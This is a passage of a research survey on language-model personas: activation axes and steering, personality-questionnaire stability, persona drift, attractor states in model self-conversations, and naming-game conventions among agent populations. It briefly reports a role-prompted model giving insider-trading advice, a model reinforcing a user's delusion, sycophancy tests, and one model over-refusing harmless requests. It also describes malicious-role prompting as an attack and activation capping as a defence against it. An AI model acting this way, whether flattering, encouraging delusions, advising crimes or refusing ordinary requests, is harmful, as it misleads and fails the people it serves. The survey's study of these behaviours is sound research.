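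The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fanciful roles such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants, evaluators and reviewers were at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, were almost at the consultants' end, but they were nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main direction measures how closely a model resembles its default Assistant. To measure this resemblance directly, they subtracted the average role vector from the average activations of ordinary answers and called the result the assistant axis.

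The model was told to pretend in every role, so the axis may partly measure whether it is pretending at all. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines a model's finer-grained features and finds that those separating the Assistant from a role overlap somewhat with those separating the Assistant from a story. It uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale.

Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the Assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with descriptions of therapists and consultants and less often with a religious calling. The axis's association with being an AI probably came later.

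The researchers also followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end in coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near that end. They moved away when users disclosed painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice or pressed them to describe their inner experience.

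The content of the latest message mattered most, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. A conversation can therefore also restore the default persona. In one test, a prompt made Qwen 3 32B play a broker who arranged insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. However, coding does not always keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions across many of the 23 models it tested.

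### Is a direction a personality?

A direction in a model's activations can correlate with a trait without causing it. Conversations about grief and about software use different words, so the model's activations would differ between them even if its character stayed the same. To test whether a direction causes a trait, researchers change the activations along that direction and check whether the model's behavior changes.

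Lu and colleagues did this by setting a minimum $\tau$ for the activations' position on the axis. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the minimum is 5 and an answer's position is 2, the rule adds 3 units of $v$. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. In two models, the rule cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings partly for their results on such prompts, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones. But the rule also worked in conversations they had not used to choose the settings. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening an AI mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the minimum in place, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not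 reinforce the delusion.

Position on the axis therefore reflects more than the topic, but it does not determine character. Lu and colleagues found that the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) raise the deeper problem that many different directions can have the same effect. Suppose a layer has two activations and the later layers respond only to the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then changes the output in exactly the same way, so no steering test can show which is the model's own representation of the trait. Real networks have thousands of activations per layer, and Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that whenever the output ignores some direction, infinitely many vectors are equivalent for small changes.

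In one set of experiments on two small models, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to five traits. Two methods of extracting vectors also gave similar results, even when the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. The second result is less convincing evidence, because two vectors that barely affect the text would also give similar results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran controls with random and shuffled vectors to check that their steering effects were real. Such controls can show that a vector has a specific effect, but not that it is the only vector with that effect.

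Comparing languages is another way to test whether a model has a single direction for its default persona. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant's direction from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 to 0.911 and was related to how much text is available in the language. In languages with less text, the model's ordinary answers were also farther from the helpful end of the direction. Steering away from a language's own Assistant direction made harmful role-playing prompts more effective than steering away from the English one. The model therefore seems to have related but different Assistant personas in different languages, and developers who test only in English may miss the less stable ones.

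## How stable a model's personality is

A model's personality can be stable in some ways but not others. A model that sounds the same in two conversations may still show a different personality when someone rewords a question. Its personality can also change during a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. And a model's description of itself may not match its behavior. For example, it might describe itself as cautious in every questionnaire and still gamble whenever a game allows it. Psychologists have similar problems when they study people, so much of this research began with their tests.

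### The Big Five questionnaire

The most widely used test covers five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). People rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them, usually from 1 to 5. The score for each trait is the sum of the ratings for its statements.

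Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two of these questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. They presented each statement separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the model's most probable rating. To approximate a sample of people, they combined 50 short self-descriptions with five versions each of the instructions and the answer options, which produced 1,250 profiles per model.

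They then applied psychologists' standards for a good test. A test is reliable if statements about the same trait get consistent answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings for statement $i$ across profiles, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the total score. Suppose there are two statements, each with a variance of 1. If their ratings are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. If their correlation is 0.8, the total has a variance of 3.6 and alpha is about 0.89.

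A test is valid if it measures the trait it is meant to. Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether scores on the two questionnaires correlated for the same trait (convergent validity) and correlated less for different traits (discriminant validity). They also checked whether the scores correlated with scores on other tests as they do in people (criterion validity). Agreeable people, for example, score lower on aggression.

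Base models failed these checks. In a base version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.05. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.87. It reached 0.90 in the largest PaLM model and in GPT-4o.

A model can score high on this kind of reliability without having a stable personality. Alpha depends on differences between profiles, and here those came mostly from the self-descriptions and wordings that the researchers supplied. A model that played a shy person and then an outgoing one would score well if its answers suited each character. If a model's personality were fixed, it would give the same ratings every time, so the variance would be zero and alpha would be undefined. The researchers had to drop two statements for one model because its ratings of them never varied. The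 results are good evidence that large post-trained models can play a personality coherently, but weak evidence that they have a stable one of their own.

### Wording, order and repeated tests

Researchers test stability directly by asking a model the same thing again, in either the same form or a different one. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores varied much more between tests than people's do, and that the scores were highly sensitive to changes in the input. *CAPE* (2025) describes a more systematic check that uses three versions each of the instructions, the statements, the wording of the answer options, their order and the randomness setting. It also compares answers given in isolation with answers given after earlier questions and replies.

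*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) notes that several models give unstable answers to multiple-choice questions when the order of the options changes. It reversed the four options for each of 21 questions about depression, renumbered them, and converted the answers back to the original scale, so a consistent respondent should get the same score in either order. It collected 5,250 responses per model. Another study, described in the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, statements, languages, labels and orders.

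Post-training makes a model's self-descriptions steadier. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using 27 answers per question under different system prompts and randomness settings. After post-training, variability was 40% lower for the Big Five personality traits and 45% lower for self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The post-trained models also described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

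A model may answer a personality questionnaire consistently because it is familiar with the test. *FATE-5* (2026) points out that widely available questionnaires may be in the training data. A model could have learned which answers usually go together without this affecting its other behavior.

### Self-reports and behavior

Han and colleagues therefore gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, the model was told that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user, by presenting a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's opinion that conflicted with the model's first answer. Other tasks tested for stereotyping and checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

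Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The share of links in the expected direction was higher for some larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance.

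Assigning a persona widened the gap between models' self-ratings and their behavior. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed. In regressions predicting whether a model had received the persona, the coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on how the persona was worded, while the coefficient for sycophancy was between −0.05 and 0.32.

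These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. The 52% is based on links between traits and behavior found in people, and a model's traits could be stable but organized differently. For example, a model can be agreeable and still politely keep its opinion. Han and colleagues also calculated the shares for each model separately, by testing whether small differences among its self-reports tracked differences in its behavior. If a model always describes itself the same way, there are almost no differences to compare with its behavior.

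*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing 25 models with each other on four traits. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios, so they did not need to assume that one trait predicts a different behavior. A model's self-reported score still often failed to predict how strongly it showed the trait relative to other models, which is better evidence for the gap between self-reports and behavior.

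The gap between self-report and behavior may vary, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes the match between the two as selective. Its experiments vary whether the questions concern a specific behavior or a broad trait, and whether the model answers them in the same session as the task or a separate one. Personas can also change what models write, even if they do not change choices in a card game. Serapio-García and colleagues found that assigned traits showed up in models' social media posts.

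### Assigned personas in long conversations

Outside observers can easily rate writing, which gives researchers a third measure. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with observers' ratings. They gave models personas with high, moderate or low levels of the signs of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and included a default condition with no persona. They chose ADHD partly because its signs differ from models' usual output. It also has an established questionnaire with matching versions for the person and an observer. They used 12 of its questions, for a score from 0 to 36.

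The study tested seven models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI. Each persona had three equivalent prompts: a description in words, a set of ratings on seven-point scales, and a paraphrase. The first experiment consisted of 3,473 separate conversations, about 50 for each combination of model, persona and prompt. In each one, the model described a typical workday in the first person and completed the questionnaire about itself. Three language models rated the description without seeing the persona prompt. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three models.

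The second experiment measured change within 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The partner was a language model that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The researchers collected self-reports and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Self-report, separate conversations | Observers, separate conversations | Self-report, turn 6 to turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 to turn 18 |
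|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| None (default) | 14.7 | 2.2 | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

Across separate conversations, the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings. These percentages are high partly because the personas were far apart. Rewording the prompt explained less than 1% of the variance overall, but it changed the moderate persona's average self-report by one sixth of the whole range, from 15.1 with the seven-point scales to 21.1 with the description in words. The high persona scored higher with the scales, so the two effects partly canceled out in the overall figure.

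Within conversations, the models' self-reports stayed steady, but observers' ratings of the high and moderate personas fell. For the high persona, the drop ranged from 1.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 in GPT-5.1. The average ratings may understate the change, because observers rated everything the model had written up to that point. If each rating were an average over the turns so far, the high persona's score for turns 13 to 18 alone would be about 11.4, compared with 17.5 for the first six turns.

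The self-reports probably stayed stable because the persona prompt was still in the model's context. The model could answer the questionnaire from that description, regardless of how it had been writing. A researcher who relied on self-reports alone would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the decline. The conversation may have moved to subjects that gave the model fewer chances to seem distracted or restless, and the neutral partner did little to prompt such behavior. Observers may also judge long texts differently, and they agreed with each other less as the conversations went on. Asking the model for a new workday description at the end and rating it separately would rule out some of these explanations.

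### What remains open about default personas

We can infer little about the stability of a model's default persona from the fading of an assigned one. In the default condition, observers saw almost no signs of ADHD, so their ratings could hardly fall. To test the default persona for drift, researchers would need to measure traits it visibly shows, such as patience or a fondness for lists. The models' default self-reports were also far higher than the observers' ratings. They described themselves as moderately distractible, though their writing hardly showed it.

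The fading might even be a sign of a strong default personality, if the models were returning to their usual manner. But Lu and colleagues' activation measurements, described in the previous section, showed models moving away from their default during emotional and philosophical conversations. Stability may also vary between models. The standard deviation of default self-reports across separate conversations was 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.3 for DeepSeek V3.2.

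### Claude's conversations with itself

A default persona can also change in a predictable direction. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports on pairs of Claude instances left to talk freely. In at least 90% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

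Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to settle into, and said it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which Claude had a specific task or role. When the instances could end their conversation at any time, they usually stopped after about seven turns, thanking each other but not reaching the spiritual stage.

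One proposed explanation is that each instance replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. This could explain why a small tendency grows, but not why the tendency was spiritual. Claude's personality was stable in that these conversations repeatedly took the same course, but its manner changed completely between the start and end of them.

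### What other and later models do

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with seven models, running five 60-message conversations for each. A judge model assigned each conversation to one of six phases as it progressed. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the last two phases, which are spiritual or symbolic, before the halfway point and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not follow this pattern. Models from other companies can therefore reach this state too, and not all of Anthropic's models do so consistently. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested, so a check by human readers would be useful.

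Six of the models completed a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and their average scores rose on all four scales after these conversations. Haiku declined to complete it. Several models also responded safely to harmful requests more often. This would benefit users and the public, but the spiritual content may not be the cause, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, which is worse for users.

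The tendency may be weakening in newer Claude models. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behavior than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Models may also have characteristic endpoints when they have something to discuss. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with copies of themselves and with other models. They represented each reply as a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and compared the final replies using the score

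$$S(A) = \min_{B \ne A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model $A$'s final replies from their own center, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply from $A$ and one from $B$. Because $d^2(A,B)$ always equals $W(A) + W(B)$ plus the squared distance between the two centers, the score cannot fall below 1, and two models whose replies had the same center and spread would score 2. Ko and Geiping interpret scores above 1 as separation. The eight models they list scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four of them scored below 2.

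Their control experiments are more convincing. Conversations repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and models still differed from one another when they had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew other models toward its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model's apparent personality in a group may therefore depend on its partners.

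### Identical agents that come to differ

If partners can change a model's manner, copies of one model might develop different personalities by meeting different partners. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) was an early test of this idea. Its ten agents all ran on the same small Llama 2 model and started with no memories or assigned personalities, at random positions on a 50 × 50 grid. At each step, each agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, updated a written summary of its situation, and moved or stayed where it was.

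The researchers gave each agent the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types, before the first step and after the hundredth. Nine agents started with the same type, but by the end they had five types, all of them new. The agents also invented caves and hidden treasure and told their neighbors about them. In repeated runs, agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that could not.

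The test probably exaggerates these differences. It splits each of four scales at the middle, and at the start the agents were close to the middle on three of them. The one agent with a different type differed from the others only in its name and position, so a tiny change in the prompt could change an agent's type. The isolated agents also differed from each other. Takata and colleagues would have needed to test each agent several times at the end to show that it had a lasting personality.

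*OpenLife* (2026) uses a better measure, based on how easily agents can be told apart by their writing. When agents wrote without a message to answer, their texts were almost indistinguishable in early April but became more distinct by mid-May and stayed so through June. Their messages in the shared chat remained almost indistinguishable. The researchers also changed the system prompt during the run, so they could not cleanly separate the effects of interaction from the effects of the new instructions.

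Agents with the same parameters can differ only because of the text they receive, including their written memories. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) objects that earlier studies observed agents becoming different without isolating the mechanism. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating it by swapping memories between agents. Its 50 agents started with different assigned personas, but all used the same model and kept notes on what happened to them.

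The researchers took one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and combined its memory with the personas of 20 others. This moved the recipients about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent on a set of personality measures. Giving recipients the persona instead of the memory had nearly the same effect. When the researchers exchanged two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. All 20 memory transfers used the same extreme agent, so a milder agent's memory might have less influence, but they are good evidence that written memory can carry a personality. If so, an agent's stability depends partly on what it writes down and whether anyone edits that record.

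### A minimum test

A claim that a model has a stable personality needs at least three kinds of evidence. To test whether a model is unusually cautious by default, for example, researchers should run it without a persona prompt and compare it with several other ordinary assistants.

For the self-report, researchers would ask the model about its caution using different wordings and option orders, in separate conversations and at several points in long ones. For the observer rating, people or models would rate passages of equal length from the beginning, middle and end of conversations, without knowing which model wrote them. For behavior, the model would make choices that have consequences within a task, such as when to stop turning over cards. The researchers should decide in advance which choices count as cautious.

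They could then calculate, separately for each measure, how much of the variation comes from differences between models:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the models' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the typical variance of one model's scores across wordings, conversations and stages of a conversation. If these are 9 and 1, $R$ is 0.9. If both are 9, $R$ is 0.5, and a single score is weak evidence of which model produced it. Unlike Cronbach's alpha in the questionnaire study, $R$ rises when each model's scores vary less. Adding a model with an extreme persona would inflate $R$, so the comparison should use ordinary assistants.

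A high $R$ on all three measures is still not enough to show a stable personality, because a model could consistently call itself cautious while taking risks. The three measures should also rank the models in roughly the same order. Han and colleagues had self-reports and behavior but no observers, while Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had self-reports and observers but no choices with consequences. If only self-reports and observer ratings agree, the evidence supports just a claim about a stable way of writing.

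## How groups of agents settle on shared names

Copies of one model can diverge if they meet different partners and remember different things, but meetings and memory can also bring them into agreement. The letter game in the first section is a version of an older experiment called the naming game.

### Six conversations among four agents

In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. A speaker and a listener meet at random. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The table shows each agent's list after each conversation in one possible game.

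| Conversation | Word | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana to Ben | mip | mip | mip | none | none |
| 2. Cal to Dee | tob | mip | mip | tob | tob |
| 3. Ben to Cal | mip | mip | mip | tob, mip | tob |
| 4. Ana to Cal | mip | mip | mip | mip | tob |
| 5. Cal to Dee | mip | mip | mip | mip | tob, mip |
| 6. Ben to Dee | mip | mip | mip | mip | mip |

After two conversations, each word has two users. Ben happens to speak next, which gives "mip" a third. If Cal had spoken to Ben instead, "tob" would have gained the third user and might have won. After the fourth conversation, three of the four agents can say only "mip", so a random speaker has a 75% chance of saying it. Random pairing carries words from one pair to another. If Ana only ever met Ben, and Cal only ever met Dee, both words would stay in use. Memory matters because a word that failed in one conversation can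 succeed in a later one, as "mip" did with Cal.

### From artificial agents to people

Luc Steels introduced the game in 1995 to study how artificial agents could build a vocabulary. In 2006 Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and others simplified it to the rules above. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues describe the game's three stages in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Agents first collect competing words, then their lists begin to overlap, and finally one word quickly displaces the rest. The number of conversations $N$ agents need to reach agreement is roughly proportional to $N^{3/2}$. A population 100 times as large therefore needs about 1,000 times as many conversations, or ten times as many per agent.

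Centola and Baronchelli ran the game with people in 2015. Groups settled on one name when any player could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups did not reach global agreement when players had only a few fixed neighbors. Several participants later said they had guessed during the game that their partner was changing.

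### The experiment with language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues changed the rules slightly for language models. Both agents in a pair chose a letter at the same time, and each gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Instead of a word list, each agent had a text record of its last five interactions, showing both players' choices, the points and its recent score. The letters were shuffled in every prompt, so agents could not agree by picking the first one.

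The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. Llama-2, the oldest, was the only one whose agents had not agreed on a letter by about round 15. If a round means 24 pairings, as in the group's later papers, each agent had made about 30 choices by then. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 and with all 26 letters available. Larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. Populations still reached agreement when the researchers reworded the prompt in two other styles and replaced the letters with random six-character strings.

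### A preference that appears only with experience

Some letters won far more often than others, although equivalent letters should win equally often. The clearest test used only two letters, Q and M. The researchers first asked single agents with empty memories to choose between them, 5,000 times for Llama-3 and 10,000 times for each other model. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. The researchers then ran 40 populations per model.

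| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

(For Llama-2, the published count for Q is 4,090, evidently a misprint for 4,990.) Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result collective bias. The evidence is strong for the three Llama models. Single Llama-3 agents leaned slightly toward Q, so a small undetected preference for M cannot explain why M won every time. The evidence for Claude is weak, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the options. Llama-3 populations always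 chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs.

The researchers traced the bias in Llama-3.1 to its third choice. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Neither habit favors Q or M. But an agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the share choosing M was 51% on the first choice, 49% on the second and 56% on the third. More agents then succeeded with M and repeated it, so its lead grew.

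So the preference exists in a single agent, but a test with an empty memory doesn't reveal it. Researchers could find the asymmetry by giving one agent invented histories, but they would still need to know how often each history occurs in play, because from the second choices alone they would wrongly predict that Q wins. Collective bias is emergent in that sense, and a developer who tests only a model's first response would not detect it. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found such an asymmetry in the base version of Llama-3.1, so post-training is not necessary for it.

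### How many agents it takes to change a convention

To test how firmly populations held their conventions, the researchers filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter. They then added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The last two columns of the table show how many committed agents it took to convert the whole population. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. With fewer committed agents than needed, both letters stayed in use.

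M was harder to replace than Q in all three Llama models, and Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. For Claude, replacing either name took the same share of committed agents, which fits the weak evidence that it had a collective bias. In the human version of this experiment, which Centola and others published in 2018, the share needed was about 25%.

The model comparisons are only approximate. Llama-3 agents played in groups of 48 and remembered three interactions instead of five. For the other models, the population had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Each condition also had only ten runs, or three for Llama-3.

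### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the software reduces an agent's options to the matched word after each success, as in the classic game, so repeating that word is trivial.

The second objection is data leakage, the possibility that a model reproduces a result from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge on one choice, though less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that agents may simply be reproducing patterns from training text about such games.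 They doubted that disguising the names would help, since a model could still recognize the game's structure.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the word-deleting rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not make agreement across a population easy. If Ana and Ben commit to "mip" after their first success, and Cal and Dee commit to "tob", each pair is doing what the models recommend. But the group never agrees, because agents have to give up words that have worked before in order to converge.

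Later experiments answer the first objection more directly. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, wrote out the memory rule as equations. A full memory drops only its oldest entry, whether or not the agents matched, and most populations still converged. De Nobili and colleagues kept the deletion rule but let a language model decide whether to accept the speaker's word. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the listener accepts a word already on its list, and $\phi$ the probability that it accepts a new one, in which case it discards its old words. For a large population with two words left, their theory predicts agreement only if

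$$3\pi - 2\phi - 1 > 0.$$

The classic game has $\pi = 1$ and $\phi = 0$, so the left side is 2. If $\phi$ rises to 0.5, $\pi$ must be above two thirds, so deleting words after a match does not guarantee agreement. In one of their conditions, 150 copies of a small Phi-3 model had not agreed after 175,000 conversations.

On data leakage, the reply stressed that models believed they had a single partner, as expected from a prompt that described 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2. This belief does show that the agents were not deliberately steering a population toward agreement. But a model's answers about a game are limited evidence of how it plays, and this applies to the questions both sides asked. In a larger test of 12 models, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that whether a model recognized an experiment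 did not predict any of its measured behavior.

Leakage could explain some of the results better than others. Training data could easily have taught the models to repeat a successful choice, although the points alone would also encourage this. It could also have taught them that such games end in agreement, so the consensus does little to settle the dispute. But an agent that expects agreement still wouldn't know which letter to choose. Copies of a model may share a favorite, as with the letter A, but this doesn't require them to remember the experiment.

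The results with committed minorities are somewhat better evidence against leakage. Groups of models copying the published human tipping experiment should have tipped when the minority reached around 25%, but the actual thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. The reply argues instead that agents following the known optimal strategy would have kept the established letter. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a player who understands coordination games would also switch once enough partners had, and models could have learned about tipping from the human experiment.

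Training-data leakage is least able to explain the collective bias and the populations that switched unaided. Llama-3.1 could not have learned from a published experiment to abandon Q for M. Its lopsided response to its own history explains both results. The models' general knowledge of coordination games may well shape how each agent plays, but which name a population chooses depends on details that no one is likely to have written down.

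Barrie and Törnberg suggested testing models on a game they could not have seen. Bin Tareaf tried a simpler change, rewarding agents for mismatches, and reports that this did not reverse convention formation. If that means the agents kept matching even when they lost points for it, the result supports the critics, at least for the small models in that study.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

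Flint and colleagues, the original study's three researchers and one other, later examined group size. Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, so they used simulated agents that drew their choices from a table of probabilities. To build the table, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each possible memory. With two words and five remembered interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, including the shorter ones at the start of a game. In checks, the simulations closely matched populations of real language-model agents.

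The experiments used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 word pairs from a test of social stereotypes. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where agents had started out neutral. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical preferences in all four models, but Phi and QwQ populations tended to settle on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his".

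As groups grew, the favored word won more often, until it won every time. Chance matters less in larger groups. Suppose each agent's first choice is M with probability 52%. In a group of 25, Q would get more first choices about 42% of the time. In a group of 10,000, this would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts. The same reasoning applies to a preference that appears only after a few interactions.

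The critical size, above which the outcome was always the same, depended on both the model and the words. It was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". To predict what happens in very large groups, Flint and colleagues used an equation for how the share of agents with each memory changes over time. In slightly different notation, it is

$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} T_{ab \to m}\, s_a s_b - s_m.$$

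Here $s_m$ is the share of agents with memory $m$, and $T_{ab \to m}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $a$ will have memory $m$ after meeting one with memory $b$. The sum counts agents arriving at memory $m$, and the last term counts those leaving it. The equation has no random term, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

For most combinations of model and words, agreement on the favored word is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Agreement on the other word is sometimes stable too. But large Llama populations never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", so the rules don't guarantee a convention.

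*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether agreement above the critical size is still a norm, since repeated runs all end the same way. For Lewis, a convention is arbitrary as long as an alternative would have worked too. When agreement on the other word is also stable, a group that started with that word would keep it, so the shared choice still seems arbitrary in this sense. The case for calling the result a convention is weaker when agreement on the other word is unstable, as with Q in Llama-3.1.

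### Replications in 2026

Bin Tareaf repeated the game with 24 agents and ten names, using 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of the models formed a convention in at least 90% of runs, and the other two never formed one. But six models reached agreement by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the scoring rule could detect it. In the five of these with detailed records, agents agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list.

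The agents had all seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, these five models needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name. They therefore shared a preference for the name itself, and the common order had sped up the agreement. This resembles the letter A result more than a convention that agents negotiate from a neutral start. The 2025 study had avoided this effect of order by shuffling the letters throughout.

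Agreement in these small models also depended on the prompt's format, which should not matter. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description in a table. Committed minorities overturned the convention in seven models. The minority had to be 20% of the population in two models and at least 30% in the other five, but these thresholds are rough because the test included only a few minority sizes.

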